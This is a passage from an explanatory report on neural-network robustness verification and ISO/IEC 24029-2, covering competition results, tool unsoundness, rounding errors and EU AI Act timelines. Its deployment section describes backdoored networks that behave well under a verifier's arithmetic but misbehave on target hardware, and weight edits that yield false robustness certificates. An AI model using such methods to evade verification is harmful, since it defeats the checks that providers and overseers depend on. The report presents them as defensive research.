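Six years later, Liu and colleagues still used this method as their state-of-the-art baseline and described transformer verification as being at "a very early stage". They noticed that a second plane, 4*u* + 3*v* − 12 in the example above, is also never above the product. This plane is exact at (3, 4), where the original plane is least accurate. Their method combines the two planes. In 1,400 tests on ten models, including TinyBERT, it gave tighter bounds for most tasks but took longer.

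### How far the tools reach

The best evidence on current tools comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same instances, using hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the 24 regular benchmarks contained 3,373 instances.

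The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It bounds each unit between linear functions, much as in the transformer method, then uses branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code.

The overall figure hides large differences between benchmarks:

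| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs (binarized) | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
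| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Nearly a third of all instances come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. Without it, the winner's share falls to 91%. Some proposers also removed easy instances beforehand, so neither percentage measures how often a developer would succeed on their own network.

Verification tools have improved on older problems such as ACAS Xu, whose properties originally took from seconds to days to check, with some runs never finishing. Three tools now solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the time limit. Network size alone does not determine whether verification succeeds, since α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on 77 instances with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The VGG16 properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

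Training also affects what a tool can prove. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, but α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of the 60 selected instances. One of these networks classifies 84% of test images correctly, and the tool could certify 66% as both correct and robust to changes of 2 levels per colour value on the 0–255 scale. For a network of the same design trained for changes of 8 levels, the figures were only 57% and 35%. A developer who wants stronger proofs may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

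### Wrong answers

Software that implements a sound method can still have bugs. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, while α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. SobolBox is unsound by design, because it samples the network and reports a proof if the sampled outputs look safe.

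The real number of false proofs could be higher. For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. This matters most for the vision transformers, where the tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances, 77 more than any other tool. The benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. On another benchmark, the organisers penalised ACT on 7 of the 8 instances for which other tools had found counterexamples, so its transformer result needs independent confirmation.

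A developer can guard against such errors by running two unrelated tools. A better solution would be for verifiers to output proofs that a small, separate program can check, and the organisers have made this a long-term goal.

### Language models

Proofs about language models cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, for a handful of short inputs. This is an advance because GPT-2 is larger than TinyBERT, but a guarantee about attention in early layers does not establish anything definite about the text the model produces.

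Robustness to changes in wording is also hard to specify. Verifiers check all points within a small distance of an embedding, but most of these points don't correspond to any word, and a paraphrase may lie far outside the region. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning. According to the paper, SMT solvers and abstract interpretation so far work only on small networks, but proofs of individual properties should become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

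Among other approaches, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) draws on automata theory, and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to a model's outputs. A more modest option is to verify a small network that runs alongside the language model. The safeNLP networks, for example, are meant to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, or asks for medical advice. A larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Even for these networks, the tools found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 properties, though many of these counterexamples may not match any real sentence.

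The standard's introduction says that formal methods can have problems with scale but are "still applicable to all types of neural networks". This is defensible if it means that someone has published a method for each main architecture, but it could mislead developers into expecting an answer for any network. They can usually get one for a small controller, and they have a good chance for many image classifiers if the perturbation is small, but they currently can't get one for a complete modern language model.

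### Verification research and the standard

Few research papers cite Part 2, and those that do are mostly surveys or applied work. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) and *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) cite both parts, generally alongside other AI standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which is about robustness standards under the EU AI Act, cites Part 1. The 2026 competition report doesn't mention the standard, and the people who build verifiers seem to have published no objections to it.

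This neglect is understandable, because the public part of Clause 6 summarises methods that these researchers invented, and they already have their own technical standard, VNN-LIB. It is a file format for stating a domain and a property so that different tools can read them. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one, which global robustness and comparisons between networks often require. All 24 regular benchmarks were available in this version. A developer could use Clause 5 to choose the domain and property, then state them in VNN-LIB precisely enough for a verifier.

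## The life cycle and conformity of high-risk AI in the EU

A developer usually verifies a network before release, but its hardware, inputs and weights can all change afterwards. Clause 7 of Part 2 is six pages long and covers robustness during the life cycle, but only its headings are public. The clause has four stages: design and development, verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring.

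### Design and validation

The design stage has two activities, "Identifying the recognized features" and "Checking separability". The first presumably applies the relevance property from Clause 5 to find which parts of an input drive the output. Separability usually means how clearly a network keeps two classes apart, which a verifier can measure. In the example network, *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). The input (1, 0.5) gives 1.0 and belongs to class A, while (1, −0.5) gives −1.0 and belongs to class B. If each coordinate can move by up to 0.3, *y* is at least 0.4 around the first input and at most −0.4 around the second, so the two sets of outputs stay at least 0.8 apart.

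The headings for validation are "Covering parts of the input domain" and "Measuring perturbation impact". For the first, the developer can calculate the share of the domain on which a property holds. Suppose *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and *x*₂ between −1 and 1. The label then depends only on whether *x*₂ is positive, so changes of up to 0.3 can alter it only in a strip around *x*₂ = 0. The network is stable on the other 70% of the domain. For the second, the developer can repeat the calculation for changes of other sizes. The stable share is 90% for changes of up to 0.1 and 50% for changes of up to 0.5. These figures are harder to manipulate than a proof around one hand-picked input, although the developer still chooses the domain.

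Perturbations can also occur together. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 requires evaluators to assess each one separately where possible, and then to assess meaningful combinations. The same precaution makes sense for proofs, because a network that withstands noise and rotation separately may still fail on an image that is both noisy and rotated.

### Deployment and rounding errors

Deployment often involves moving a network to hardware with different arithmetic, which can affect its robustness. The draft of Part 3 recommends assessing the effect with statistical methods. The assessment must consider changes in the arithmetic of each operation and the reordering of expressions, and the draft refers readers to subclause 7.4 of Part 2 for details of both.

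Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers normally run networks with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits.

Rounding can make even the example network return the wrong label. For the input (16,777,216, 0.5), the hidden units should give 16,777,216.5 and 16,777,215.5, so *y* is 1 and the label is A. In exact arithmetic, the label is also A for every change of up to 0.3. But the 32-bit format can't represent either hidden value, and the usual rounding rule turns both into 16,777,216. The computer then gets *y* = 0 and returns B. It would get the correct answer if it calculated the same terms in a different order, as (*x*₁ − *x*₁) + (*x*₂ + *x*₂).

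*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) looked for such failures in three image classifiers. The certifier, built by other researchers, had a machine-checked proof of correctness and did its own calculations without rounding. It approves an input if the chosen label's margin over the alternatives is greater than *L* × ε, where *L* limits how fast that margin can change and ε is the size of the perturbation. In the example network, *L* is 2 and *y* is 1.0 at (1, 0.5), so this check approves any change below 0.5.

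Murray found false certificates for all three classifiers, but only at perturbation sizes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The standard sizes for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3, and at those sizes the search found no counterexample for any certified test image. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at sizes up to about 0.009.

The results were worse when an attacker could alter the weights. Murray added a million to the value entering each unit of the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, and adjusted the output layer to cancel this out. In exact arithmetic the change has almost no effect, but in floating point it causes large rounding errors, like the large *x*₁ above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard size, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to the other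 two classifiers produced counterexamples for 2.5% and 7.9% of certificates. The search was not exhaustive, so the true figures may be higher.

An attacker can also exploit the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks with backdoors that respond to the order or precision of the calculations on a particular machine. Such a network can behave well in the verifier's calculations but still misbehave on the target hardware, and all the verifiers tested were vulnerable. Increasing the verifier's precision would not help, because it would still analyse a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs.

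Rounding therefore looks like a minor problem for a provider that trains its own network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic. It matters more if the hardware uses fewer bits or the weights come from someone the provider has no reason to trust.

One remedy is to prove that the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error. Within 0.3 of (1, 0.5), *y* is at least 0.4 and the 32-bit rounding error is less than one millionth, so the proof also holds for the deployed network. Murray built a certifier that does this for a simple class of ReLU networks in milliseconds per input. It rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A proof assistant has checked the underlying mathematics, but not the Python program that applies it.

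### Operation and monitoring

The last two headings in Clause 7 are "Robustness on a domain of operation" and "Changes in robustness". A proof remains valid as long as the weights and the arithmetic stay the same, but the inputs may drift out of the domain it covers. A provider could monitor this drift by recording how many real inputs fall inside the domain. The draft of Part 3 requires users of statistical methods to collect representative data regularly and repeat the assessment, at a frequency that depends on the risk.

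If the weights change, the old proof no longer applies and the provider has to run the verifier again. For networks that keep learning in service, the draft of Part 3 requires assessments on both the old and the new data. Repeating a proof after every update may be practical for a small controller that takes seconds to verify, but probably not for a network that takes hours.

### What the AI Act requires

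The EU AI Act places duties on providers of two groups of high-risk systems. The first group consists of systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The second consists of AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs.

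Article 15 covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with attacks such as training data poisoning. A proof that small input changes can't alter a label may therefore be relevant to both robustness against natural noise and cybersecurity against deliberate changes. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article has no equivalent rule for robustness and gives no figure for an appropriate level.

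Harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are meant to fill in such details. Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, Article 40 gives systems that conform to it a presumption of conformity, but only with the legal requirements that the standard covers. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show that these satisfy the law.

These duties do not apply yet. The Official Journal of the European Union published the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 24 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force three days later and postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated on 21 October 2026).

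Late standards were one reason for the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. It then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the two organisations missed both dates. By late October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management systems.

In the omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) will also give machinery AI that meets AI Act standards a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements, until that regulation has its own standards or specifications.

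### Part 2's standing in Europe

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is not a harmonised standard. It would become one only if CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard and the Commission then cited it in the Official Journal.

European adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2 once looked likely. BSI's *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2* shows that JTC 21, the European AI committee that had worked on the text, proposed adopting the standard while it was still a draft. The initial review of the proposal closed on 10 January 2023, according to CEN/CENELEC's project record, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*.

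The project was still at the "preliminary" stage in August 2024, a year after ISO/IEC published the standard, according to a committee dashboard reproduced in the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). By then JTC 21 had adopted several other ISO/IEC documents, including those on AI terminology and risk management. According to the dashboard's note on Part 1, a technical report can't satisfy the Commission's request, and not much more content is available because robustness is "the frontier of research".

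The public record shows no later progress. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists the 24029 series among the major international standards but not among the European ones. The list is selective, so the omission is only weak evidence that the adoption project has stalled.

Adoption would not guarantee citation. JTC 21 has also been working to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, but ETUC's February 2026 newsletter explains that it is not intended to become a harmonised standard. The committee wrote its own quality management standard for that purpose. It had earlier declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the specific European context.

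### The European robustness standard

JTC 21 responded to the Commission's request on robustness with prEN 18229, the *AI trustworthiness framework*. StandICT.eu's undated call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21 prEN AI*, describes a single standard covering logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 later split it into two parts, and then into five.

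In February 2026, Part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* covered both accuracy and robustness, and the working group was about to send its text to the Commission before a public enquiry. By July, the Luxembourg data sheet listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. DIN's entries in the German catalogue list accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5) as separate projects, both with a start date of 4 August 2026.

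| Subject | February 2026 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Part 1 | Part 1 |
| Transparency | Part 1 | Part 2 |
| Human oversight | Part 1 | Part 3 |
| Accuracy | Part 2 | Part 4 |
| Robustness | Part 2 | Part 5 |

The old numbers can mislead buyers. DIN still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes transparency. Anyone who orders this draft, dated January 2027, will probably receive the rules on transparency.

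The new robustness project began only 16 months before the Annex III duties take effect, and the later stages of standardisation can take a long time. The quality management standard failed its first vote, in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, and the European Parliament gives October as its publication date. A robustness standard could still be published before the duties apply, but providers who wait for it may have little time to change their systems.

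JTC 21 treats unfinished drafts as confidential, and the public descriptions of Part 5 do not mention ISO/IEC 24029-2. The European standard could list formal methods as an option, require them for certain systems, or leave them out. Requiring them for every high-risk system would be unrealistic because many networks are too large to verify formally.

### Uptake outside the AI Act

Denmark, India and Norway (as NS-ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023) have adopted Part 2 as a national standard identical to the ISO/IEC (2023) text, and the United Kingdom has adopted an equivalent one. The Danish version, DS/ISO/IEC 24029-2, doesn't have the "EN" that marks a European standard, and it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

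In shipping, Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) lists Part 2 among the standards that developers and assessors may use. Bureau Veritas is a classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and checks that they comply. The five types of validation method in its guidelines are mathematical proof, statistics, field tests, simulation and evaluation against quality attributes. The guidelines do not cover language models.

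The sample report in the guidelines relies on testing. It sets the minimum acceptable accuracy under adversarial noise at 0.85, and the ship-detection network scores 0.88 on average but 0.83 at worst. The report treats values above 0.85 as a sign of strong robustness, so it seems to apply the threshold to the average. A formal criterion would have to hold in the worst case. However, Bureau Veritas expects developers to justify their acceptance criteria, which ISO/IEC does not in Clause 5, and it can reject overly lenient criteria for checks during operation.

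### What a provider can do with Part 2 now

A provider can use Part 2 voluntarily to produce evidence for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. Under Annex IV of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how the system meets the requirements and list any other relevant standards it has applied, which would include Part 2.

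Suppose the two-input network is a safety component in a water supply, which is an Annex III use. The inputs are pressure readings, each accurate to within 0.3, and class A means that the pump may keep running. The provider could record:

- the domain, which is all readings within 0.3 of (1, 0.5), with the sensor's data sheet as the justification
- the property, which is that the label is A throughout the domain
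- the verifier and its version, the arithmetic of the deployed network and the allowance for rounding
- the result, including any inconclusive runs and counterexamples elsewhere in the domain of use

The proof would be better evidence than a high score on a few thousand noisy readings because it rules out every failure of the stated kind. Another engineer could repeat it, and an assessor could challenge the choice of 0.3. The work would probably remain useful once a European standard appears, since any serious assessment of robustness has to state which changes the system should withstand.

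However, the proof covers only one component, while Article 15 applies to the whole system. The proof does not show what happens if a sensor fails, a valve sticks or an operator ignores an alarm. It also addresses only robustness. If A is the wrong decision at (1, 0.5), the network makes the same wrong decision for nearby inputs. The proof also offers no protection against poisoned training data or stolen passwords.

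Part 2 also does not set a minimum level of robustness, so conforming to it cannot show that a system's level is "appropriate". The provider has to justify the level based on the risks, for example by showing how often real readings come close enough to the decision boundary for sensor error to change the label. For most systems, formal proof can supply only part of the case, and the rest will depend on testing, backup systems and monitoring.
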